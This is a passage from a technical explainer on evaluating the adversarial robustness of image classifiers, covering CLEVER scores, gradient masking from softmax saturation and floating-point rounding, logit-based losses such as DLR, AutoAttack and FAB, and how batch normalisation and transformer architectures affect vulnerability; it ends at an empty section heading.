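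If the estimate of K were always high enough, no attack could find a perturbation smaller than the CLEVER score. Weng and colleagues checked this on ImageNet networks, using the least likely class as the target. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack found a smaller perturbation on 4% of images for MobileNet and ResNet-50, and on 25% for Inception v3, where Weng and colleagues describe the differences as fairly small. On a small CIFAR10 network, with the second most likely class as the target, the score averaged 0.60 but the attack's perturbations averaged 0.26. CLEVER can therefore be more than double the correct value even when no one is trying to deceive it.

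Random sampling can miss a small region where the margin drops steeply, whereas an attack searches for such regions. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gives an extreme example in which each pixel is rounded to one of 255 evenly spaced levels before entering a vulnerable network. The rounding hardly affects the pictures or the perturbations that fool the network. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly chosen point is almost certainly zero. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

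A staircase function has no Lipschitz constant, because its jumps are infinitely steep, and CLEVER is arguably not meant for such functions. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant finite. By narrowing the ramps, he can make the chance that any sample lands on one as small as he likes. He concludes that CLEVER's estimate of a bound isn't guaranteed to be a bound.

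In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can compute gradients as if the rounding left the picture unchanged. With this correction, reducing the colour depth of ImageNet pictures from 8 bits to 3 lowered the average score of a DenseNet from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust. They also note that CLEVER works on logits, which avoids saturation in the softmax.

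The same paper proposes a second version of the score that uses the gradient at the picture and a limit on how quickly the gradient can change nearby. If b is the L2 norm of the margin's gradient at the picture and a is the limit on its change per unit of distance, the guaranteed distance is

(−b + √(b² + 2a · m(x))) / a

In the curved example, a is 8 and b is 1.13, which gives 0.33. This is much closer to the true 0.35 than the earlier guarantee of 0.26. For a real network, however, Weng and colleagues have to estimate a by sampling as well. On a small CIFAR10 network, the new score was slightly higher on average than the original when the target was the second most likely class (0.026 versus 0.024), but lower for random targets (0.036 versus 0.049).

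Neither version resolves Goodfellow's practical objection. Correcting for a staircase requires knowing that it is there, and unintended rounding errors inside the network can also make gradients vanish. CLEVER then returns a high score without any warning.

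## When does a small gradient hide a vulnerable model?

A vanishing gradient can make a model look more robust than it is, whether robustness is measured by an attack or by a score like CLEVER. If PGD fails on an image where the loss gradient is almost zero, the margin may be nearly flat there, so small perturbations have little effect. But the loss may instead be flat because the model is very confident, even though the margin is still steep and the boundary is close. This saturation is one cause of gradient masking, in which a model still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer help an attacker find them.

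The formula for the loss gradient shows how saturation happens. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss for true class y is

L = −z_y + ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Its slope with respect to a wrong class's logit zᵢ is pᵢ, and its slope with respect to z_y is p_y − 1. Each slope is an error in a probability, since the ideal values are 0 for a wrong class and 1 for the true class. The input gradient multiplies each error by the gradient of its logit and adds up the results:

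∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Their probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, so the formula is the same as

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ · (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y)

Each bracket measures how fast one wrong class gains on the true class. The norm of the loss gradient is at most 1 − p_y times the norm of the largest bracket, so it approaches zero as p_y approaches one, even if the margin is steep.

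Suppose a two-class model has a loss gradient with an L2 norm of 0.001 on each of two pictures. On the first, the true class has a probability of 0.9. The margin is then 2.2, the norm of its gradient is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and the estimated distance to the boundary is 220. An all-black CIFAR10 image is about 55 from an all-white one, so this picture is safe if the estimate is roughly right. On the second, the true class has a probability of 0.999999. The margin is 13.8, the norm of its gradient is 1,000, and the estimated distance to the boundary is about 0.014.

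### Rounding and underflow

Multiplying the two-pixel model's logits by a constant produces saturation without moving the boundary. The table shows what happens to three attacks in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, starting from the picture (0.9, 0.4) with α = 0.1 for the raw and sign steps:

| Logits multiplied by | Margin | 1 − p | L2 norm of loss gradient | Raw attack | Sign attack | DeepFool's step |
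|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 10 steps | 6 steps | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| 10 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | Never moves | 6 steps | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| 100 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 (exact value 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵) | Never moves | Never moves | (−0.6, 0.2) |

With the logits multiplied by 10, the raw attack would need nearly five million steps in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it makes no progress, because its first step would change x₁ by 6 × 10⁻⁹, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.9 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the sum rounds back to 0.9. The sign attack works as before because it uses only the signs of the slopes.

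At 100, the sign attack fails because of underflow, which happens when a number is too close to zero for the computer to store. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so 10⁻⁸⁷ becomes exactly zero and has no sign for the attack to follow. DeepFool still works, since it uses the logits and never computes these probabilities.

Rounding can distort the gradient at much smaller margins than underflow does. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so it can store 2 × 10⁻⁹, but 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1. Once the margin passes about 17, the factor p_y − 1 becomes zero while the wrong classes' probabilities remain nonzero, so the gradient loses only the true class's term.

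In the two-pixel model, this halves the gradient's length but leaves its signs right, because the logits are m/2 and −m/2 and their terms point the same way. Adding m/2 to both logits makes them m and 0. The probabilities don't change, but B's logit is now constant and contributes nothing to the gradient. When these logits are multiplied by 10, rounding removes A's term as well, so the sign attack fails at a factor of 10 instead of 100.

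*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that exp(−λ) underflows at λ = 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the gradient would therefore already underflow at 10. Switching to 64-bit would make the sign attack work again at 100 for the original logits, but not for logits of 200 and 0, because p still rounds to 1 in 64-bit arithmetic once the margin exceeds about 37.

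### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, produces much the same effect through training. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) describes the procedure. A teacher network trains with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T. A student network then trains with the same division, using the teacher's output probabilities as labels. After training, the student uses T = 1. If T was 100 and the student learned to separate two classes by 5 after the division, its actual logits differ by 500, and the loss gradient underflows.

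Carlini and Wagner showed that distilled networks still have adversarial examples. Their attacks, which use differences between logits, fooled these networks as reliably as ordinary ones.

A targeted attack also avoids the problem. Its loss uses a wrong class t as the target, so the probability of t should be 1 but is close to 0. This large error means the gradient is approximately ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t and isn't scaled down towards zero. In the two-pixel model with logits multiplied by 100, the loss with target B has gradient (300, −100), and a step in the opposite direction moves the input towards the boundary.

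Tuna and colleagues also try to block targeted attacks. They pass each logit through a sigmoid or tanh function, which squeezes it into a fixed range, and again train with a high temperature that they drop afterwards. Most outputs end up on the flat parts of the function, so the loss gradient is close to zero whichever class it targets. They report large gains in robustness against gradient-based attacks on MNIST and CIFAR10, and some protection against DeepFool. But these functions preserve the order of the scores, so a white-box attacker can skip them and compute gradients from the original logits. The reported gains may therefore be mostly gradient masking.

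### Saturation in ordinary networks

A network doesn't need a special defence to saturate. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained standard networks without regularisation, which would have discouraged large weights. On a small CIFAR10 network, many of the pictures that resisted FGSM had a loss below 10⁻⁸. When an attack failed, Lee and Chandrakasan ran it again with a loss that targeted the second most likely class. These are some of the accuracies at an L-infinity budget of 4/255:

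| Network | FGSM | FGSM with retargeting | PGD | PGD with retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with batch normalisation, CIFAR10 | 28.7% | 9.9% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR10 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 49.7% | 45.5% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| VGG, TinyImageNet | 11.3% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 19.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

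The PGD columns are the fairer comparison because Lee and Chandrakasan gave ordinary PGD extra random starts to match the extra attempts. FGSM has no random start, so some of its improvement may come just from trying a second direction.

Their experiment with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, supports saturation as the cause. On another small CIFAR10 network, retargeting reduced accuracy under FGSM by 8.7 points without weight decay and 4.5 points with it. The reductions under PGD were 0.9 and 0.2 points.

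### Dividing the logits

The attacker can also undo saturation by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this on a CIFAR10 network from a defence based on neural level sets. They ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD had little success. Dividing the logits alone made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate.

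*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), by the same researchers, gives exact numbers for another defence, a ResNet-110 trained with an alternative to the usual cross-entropy loss. Under PGD at ε = 8/255, the network kept 90.2% accuracy with steps of either ε/10 or ε/2. When the researchers divided the logits by a million, accuracy fell to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. The division didn't change the network's decisions, so at least 87 of the original 90 points were due to the attack failing.

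The attacker still has to choose the constant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied the logits of an adversarially trained network by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and PGD's success changed considerably. If the logits are too small, the probabilities become nearly equal. With ten classes, each wrong class then has a weight of about 0.1 in the gradient, so the attack pushes the input toward all the wrong classes about equally instead of concentrating on the one with the nearest boundary.

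Xu and colleagues propose replacing each logit with the cosine of the angle between the features in the network's second-to-last layer and the weights for that class. A cosine lies between −1 and 1 whatever the scale of the logits, so the softmax can't saturate. They conclude that the gradient can never be zero, but their argument covers only the softmax, and the cosines could still be flat around a picture. The cosines also leave out the bias terms and the lengths of the weight vectors, so the class with the largest cosine isn't always the model's answer.

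### The margin loss and the DLR loss

A loss based directly on the logits avoids softmax. The simplest is the margin loss that Carlini and Wagner used, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. The gradient still scales with the logits, though, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could mask it.

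They therefore divide the margin by another difference between logits, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the next two have logits of 4 and 1, the loss is −1/4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −100/400, which is the same. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the picture.

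The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it can't be used to attack the two-pixel model. A version that targets class t replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t and the denominator with z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. The denominator averages the third and fourth logits because, with the third alone, it would equal the numerator when t is the third most likely class, and the loss would be constant.

Croce and Hein used Auto-PGD to compare the losses on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. Average accuracy under attack was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. Across all the versions of PGD they ran, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. On networks trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

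Cross-entropy is still useful against randomised defences, which can give different answers to the same picture. Increasing it keeps reducing the model's confidence in the true class, so the picture is more likely to still be misclassified on the next random draw. It did better than DLR on all nine randomised models that Croce and Hein tested.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail for different reasons. They are Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. The DLR attack and FAB each target the nine most likely wrong classes. The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

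The table shows the accuracies that remained on five CIFAR10 networks. The budget was 8/255, or the nearly identical 0.031 for neural level sets and k-winners-take-all:

| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
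| ResNet-110 with alternative loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the adversarially trained network, the gradient-based attacks give similar results. On the next three networks, attacking with the cross-entropy loss makes the models look much more robust than they are. The k-winners-take-all defence masks gradients differently, by making the network's output jump between nearby inputs. FAB found no adversarial examples against this defence, and Square Attack did better than both versions of Auto-PGD.

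AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original evaluation on 48 of 49 networks without randomness, by more than 10 points on 13 of them. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of its four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best one. The others trailed the best by as much as 89 points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but don't claim that it finds every adversarial example.

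### FAB and its scale invariance

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, starts from the same linear approximation as DeepFool. At the current picture x, it replaces the boundary between the true class c and a wrong class l with the hyperplane of points z where

f_l(x) − f_c(x) + (∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)) · (z − x) = 0

FAB chooses the class with the nearest hyperplane. It then finds two points on that hyperplane within the pixel limits, one nearest to the current picture and one nearest to the original. The next picture is a weighted average of the two points, pushed slightly further. In most of the experiments, the point for the original picture has a weight of at most 0.1, which is enough to keep the search from drifting away. After each misclassification, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original picture and continues.

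In the curved two-pixel example, DeepFool stops at an L2 distance of 0.71, while the true minimum is 0.35. FAB is at a distance of 0.74 after its first step and 0.46 after its second.

Croce and Hein prove that the scale of the logits has no effect on FAB. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies the whole left side of the hyperplane equation by that constant, so the same points satisfy it. The constant also cancels in the estimated distance to the hyperplane, which is a logit difference divided by the norm of a gradient difference. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither the differences nor the gradients. The later steps depend only on the hyperplane and the images, except for a final search that uses ratios of logit differences, which also stay the same. FAB therefore returns the same adversarial example. On the ResNet-110 that kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD, FAB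 reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling.

Scale invariance alone does not make an attack reliable. DeepFool is also scale-invariant when it works on the logits, yet it did badly on an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. At an L2 budget of 2, the network's accuracy was 91.6% under DeepFool and 57.8% under PGD with 100 random starts, but 0.2% under FAB with 100 starts. FAB has the advantage over DeepFool that it can restart from random points and keeps searching after the label changes.

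### The T-MIFPE loss

An attack can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits by a new factor before every step. An earlier loss, MIFPE, divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, so that the gap becomes 1. It treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Yu and colleagues replace the fixed value of 1 with a calculated value t* and call the result T-MIFPE.

T-MIFPE is based on the reasoning that the worst-case rounding error has a fixed size, so its relative effect is smallest when the gradient term for the two leading classes is as large as possible. Before the attack succeeds, that means choosing the gap t that maximises t · (1 − p). With two classes, 1 − p is 1/(1 + eᵗ), and the maximum is at t ≈ 1.28. T-MIFPE would therefore scale the two-pixel model's margin to 1.28 at the starting picture, whether its logits were originally 1 and −1 or 100 and −100.

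At this maximum, t · (1 − p) is 0.278, compared with 0.269 at t = 1, the value MIFPE uses. With so small an increase, T-MIFPE could hardly do much better than MIFPE on a two-class model, and the difference was also small in experiments with more classes. On 15 CIFAR10 networks at ε = 8/255, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was never more than 0.2 points lower with T-MIFPE than with MIFPE. On two ImageNet networks, accuracy was slightly higher with T-MIFPE.

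The gain over cross-entropy is larger. The neural-level-sets network's accuracy was 79.1% under cross-entropy and 40.1% under T-MIFPE, although the margin loss did just as well as T-MIFPE. On the other 14 CIFAR10 networks, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points more than cross-entropy did. Rounding is probably not the only reason for these smaller gains, because rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class. T-MIFPE did 0.01 points worse than cross-entropy on an MNIST network in Yu and colleagues' table, although they state that it always does better.

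T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 CIFAR10 networks, using far fewer steps. On the other network, which was trained with a defence called MMA training, accuracy was 47.1% under T-MIFPE and 39.8% under AutoAttack, so better arithmetic evidently isn't always enough. Yu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, though their analysis also covers targeted ones.

### Imbalanced gradients

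Even an accurately computed margin gradient can point an attack in the wrong direction. The margin's gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, and if one is much larger than the other, it determines the direction almost alone. Researchers call this problem imbalanced gradients. It misleads the attack most when the logit with the larger gradient soon levels off.

Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.4 in either direction. The true class has a logit of 3, and its only rival has a logit of 2. Raising the pixel lowers the true logit at a rate of 10 per unit for the first 0.05, after which the logit stays at 2.5. Lowering the pixel raises the true logit at the same rate until it levels off at 3.5. The rival's logit rises as the pixel is lowered and falls as it is raised, at a rate of 5 per unit over the whole range.

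At the start, raising the pixel by a small amount d lowers the true logit by 10d and the rival's by 5d. This shrinks the margin, so an attack on the margin raises the pixel. The margin reaches its lowest value on that side, 0.75, at a change of 0.05 and then rises, so the attack gets stuck. Lowering the pixel by 0.4 instead makes the true logit 3.5 and the rival's 4, so the model gets the picture wrong.

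The gradient here is neither small nor affected by rounding, and dividing the logits wouldn't help. DeepFool would also start in the wrong direction. An attack that raises only the rival's logit for its first few steps would lower the pixel and succeed. A random start more than 0.05 below the original value would also succeed, although random starts are less likely to work when an image has thousands of pixels.

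### Checking for a masked gradient

An evaluator can first count the exact zeros in the loss gradient on correctly classified pictures. If nearly every entry is zero, a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. A few zeros are less worrying, since some pixels may have no influence on the output. To help identify the cause, the evaluator can also compute the gradient of the margin on the same pictures. If the margin gradient is large where the loss gradient is zero, the loss has saturated.

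A more direct test is to divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and repeat the attack each time. Dividing the logits doesn't change the model's predictions, so any fall in accuracy shows a weakness in the original attack. The lowest accuracy is the best estimate of the model's robustness. If accuracy stays the same, saturation is probably not the problem, but the test can't detect imbalanced gradients or a discontinuous network.

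Raising the attack budget is a check that works for any kind of masking. With pixels between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is failing. For example, in the two-pixel model with logits multiplied by 100, the sign attack fails at every budget, although a perturbation of 0.6 is enough to fool the model.

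An attack with too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one Wide ResNet with unusually strong weight decay and another without regularisation. After correcting for saturation, they attacked both using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5. With five steps, accuracy was 7.1% for the model with weight decay and 0.1% for the other. With 100 steps, the first model's accuracy fell below 0.1%, so the weight decay had only slowed the attack.

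Adversarial examples made on another model can test a network without using its gradients. For example, the picture (0.3, 1.0), which the sign attack finds on the original two-pixel model, also fools the version with logits multiplied by 100. If such examples succeed where a white-box attack on the network itself fails, the network's gradients are probably masked. Lee and Chandrakasan saw this pattern on their small CIFAR10 network, where a black-box attack did better than a white-box one. Failure is much less informative, because the examples may not suit the network being tested.

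An attack that uses no gradients can serve the same purpose, given enough queries. On the k-winners-take-all network, Croce and Hein raised Square Attack's limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries and gave it ten restarts. Accuracy fell from 20.4% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images, so even AutoAttack's estimate of 18.5% had been too high.

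## Why do the same attacks succeed more on some architectures?

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, as opposed to the parameter values it learns in training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that before training, this arrangement hardly affects how the loss gradient grows with input size. For many standard architectures, the gradient's L1 norm grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in the input image.

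A single neuron shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum of all d pixel values. If the weights stayed the same size as d increased, the outputs would spread out more, so programmers normally start with random weights of variance 1/d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d. Each weight is also the slope of the output with respect to one pixel, so the L1 norm of the gradient, which adds up the sizes of all d slopes, is about d × 1/√d = √d. An L-infinity attack of size ε can therefore change the output by about ε√d, while the typical size of the output doesn't grow with d.

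A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The square roots are 55 and 388, so the same ε has seven times the effect on the ImageNet picture. Under Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, which kept the weights the same size, the factor would be 49. The gradient's L2 norm doesn't grow, since √(d × 1/d) = 1, so an L2 attack gets stronger on bigger pictures only if its budget grows too, as it does when the evaluator keeps the average change per pixel constant.

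In a deep network, each pixel affects the output along many paths. Wider layers add paths, but they also give neurons in the next layer more inputs, and neurons with more inputs start with smaller weights. ReLU blocks about half the signals at each layer, and doubling the variance of the weights makes up for this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that these factors cancel, so the size of a pixel's effect on the output doesn't depend on the number or width of the layers.

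Their proof assumes that each ReLU is off half the time regardless of the weights. The weights must have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and they must be uncorrelated within a neuron and independent between layers. No path may visit a layer twice, and every pixel must have the same mix of paths to the output, which is nearly true of convolutional networks. The theorem doesn't cover transformers or residual networks (whose layers add their input to their output), but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply to residual networks.

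The slope could still flatten out before the label changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) rules this out, with high probability, for random convolutional networks with two classes. In these networks, the output has absolute value at most a, its gradient has an L2 norm of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign and so change the label.

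The distance is about 1/√d of the picture's L2 norm, times a constant that depends on the architecture. For an ImageNet picture, 1/√d is 0.26%. Daniely and Mehalel also prove that one gradient step is enough. They assume a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

### Does the square-root rule survive training?

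Both theorems describe networks with random weights, which are useless as classifiers. To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network on each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the average L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and so did vulnerability to PGD. Adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it, though accuracy had started to fall by then.

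These networks used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argue in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation is why the rule held after training. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels per side to as many as 112 and trained linear classifiers without batch normalisation. Without regularisation, the attack's effect on the loss grew roughly as predicted. With weight decay, accuracy under attack on the enlarged digits was 96% to 100% of its value at the original size, and clean accuracy barely changed.

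Galloway and colleagues conclude that input dimension and vulnerability are not inherently related. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that regularisation could break the link between the two, so the groups differ mainly over how much it reduces accuracy. A linear classifier on MNIST is a much easier case than a deep network on colour photographs.

Even where the √d rule holds, it leaves room for large differences. Two architectures can grow at the same rate from different starting values, and the rule gives only the slope, not the margin. Training then changes both. Here are three imaginary two-class networks, all applied to the same CIFAR10 picture:

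| Network | Margin | L1 norm of margin gradient | Estimated L-infinity distance | L1 norm of loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 500 | 0.008 | 9.0 |
| B | 12 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| C | 12 | 1,500 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

If the estimates are right, a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016) is enough to fool A and C but not B. C is A with its logits tripled, so it is exactly as vulnerable as A, but comparing architectures by loss gradient alone would group it with B.

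### Networks with and without batch normalisation

A batch normalisation layer normalises each neuron's values over a batch of images by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, it uses stored averages instead of the batch's own mean and standard deviation. Researchers can remove these layers without changing the rest of the network, so their effect is easier to isolate than that of a whole architecture.

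Galloway and colleagues did this mostly with VGG networks, a convolutional design that originally had no batch normalisation. They attacked with 20 steps of L-infinity PGD without a random start:

| Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
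| VGG-16, ImageNet (top five guesses) | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

Batch normalisation slightly improved clean accuracy in every row and reduced accuracy under attack by 5 to 17 points. The Wide ResNet listed as having no batch normalisation still had one such layer, so its smaller difference probably underestimates the effect. For the networks that Galloway and colleagues trained themselves, the standard errors were about one point or less, so variation between random seeds can't explain the gaps.

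Batch normalisation also allows a higher learning rate, which might have made up for the loss of robustness. Galloway and colleagues therefore trained the CIFAR10 networks for up to 350 epochs (passes through the data), with a ten times higher initial rate for the normalised ones. The gap for VGG8 was still 15 points. Depth mattered as much in this experiment. Without batch normalisation, accuracy under attack fell from 55.6% with 8 layers to 40.3% with 13. But on MNIST, fully connected networks without normalisation became more robust with depth, so the effect of depth also varies.

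Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same pattern with other kinds of normalisation. They trained seven combinations of network and dataset with each of batch, layer, instance and group normalisation. All 28 normalised networks were less accurate under an L2 attack than their counterparts without normalisation.

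In their results, the choice of attack can also change the size of an architectural difference. On a CIFAR10 ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 0.25, PGD left 29.2% accuracy without batch normalisation and 9.2% with it, while Carlini and Wagner's attack left 17.1% and 8.7%. The gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so more than half of the original gap came from PGD performing poorly on the network without normalisation. On a CIFAR10 VGG16, the same change of attack widened the gap from 5 points to 10.

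The cause is still unclear. Galloway and colleagues point to a mathematical analysis in which stacked batch normalisation layers make gradients grow exponentially with depth. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) attribute the extra vulnerability to the averages that batch normalisation stores, which no longer match the signals once an attack has changed the pictures. When they calculated the averages from the attacked batch instead, the extra vulnerability disappeared. Stored averages can't be the whole explanation, because layer normalisation also made the networks of Benz and colleagues more vulnerable, even though it calculates its averages from each picture separately and stores none.

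Benz and colleagues suggest that normalisation leads networks to rely more on patterns that are useful for classification but easy to disrupt. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient after adding a little noise to the image. This similarity was lower with batch normalisation throughout ordinary training, so the gradient's direction changed more over short distances. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Measuring margins and margin gradients in the same networks would show whether normalisation made the slopes steeper, the margins smaller or both.

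### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them at every layer.

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, ran six white-box attacks on transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets with pre-training on a larger dataset. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR10 pictures that each network had classified correctly, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031:

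| Network | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 39.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 56.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Big Transfer R101x3 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-164 | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Under FGSM, the networks appear to differ by up to 62 points, but PGD and Auto-PGD remove almost all of the difference. The FGSM column therefore reflects how far a single gradient can be trusted on each network more than how close the network's decision boundary is. The zeros don't prove that the networks are equally vulnerable, because the budget was large enough to fool all of them and a smaller one might have separated them. The networks also differed in size and pre-training, so even a clear gap wouldn't have isolated the effect of attention.

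Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, controlled for more of these differences by comparing DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, to a ResNet-50 with 25 million. They trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, and the models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. Under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001, the transformer's accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet's was 17.8%. At ε = 4/255, both fell to zero. The optimiser and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) still differed, so we can't attribute the four-point gap to architecture alone.

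Bai and colleagues then trained both networks on adversarial examples and tested them at ε = 4/255:

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

The transformer's nine-point lead under AutoAttack disappeared when the ResNet used the transformer's activation function, which shows that attention wasn't needed for the higher score. This doesn't make architecture irrelevant, because the activation function is part of it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later saw a similar benefit from GELU when they trained a ResNet-50 with a gradient penalty.

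The training recipe had effects of the same size. DeiT-S's accuracy under PGD fell by 8.4 points when it was trained with the ResNet's optimiser and weaker augmentation. When it was trained with its own augmentation at full strength from the start, its accuracy under a five-step attack was only about 4%, compared with about 44% when the strength was raised gradually over the first ten epochs. Using an identical recipe for both networks would also have been unfair, because adversarial training of the ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser.

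Augmentation reversed the ranking of two models under a different kind of attack, which pastes small textured patches onto the picture. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but adding two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods raised the ResNet-50 to 52.4%.

### Gradient variation in a 2026 comparison

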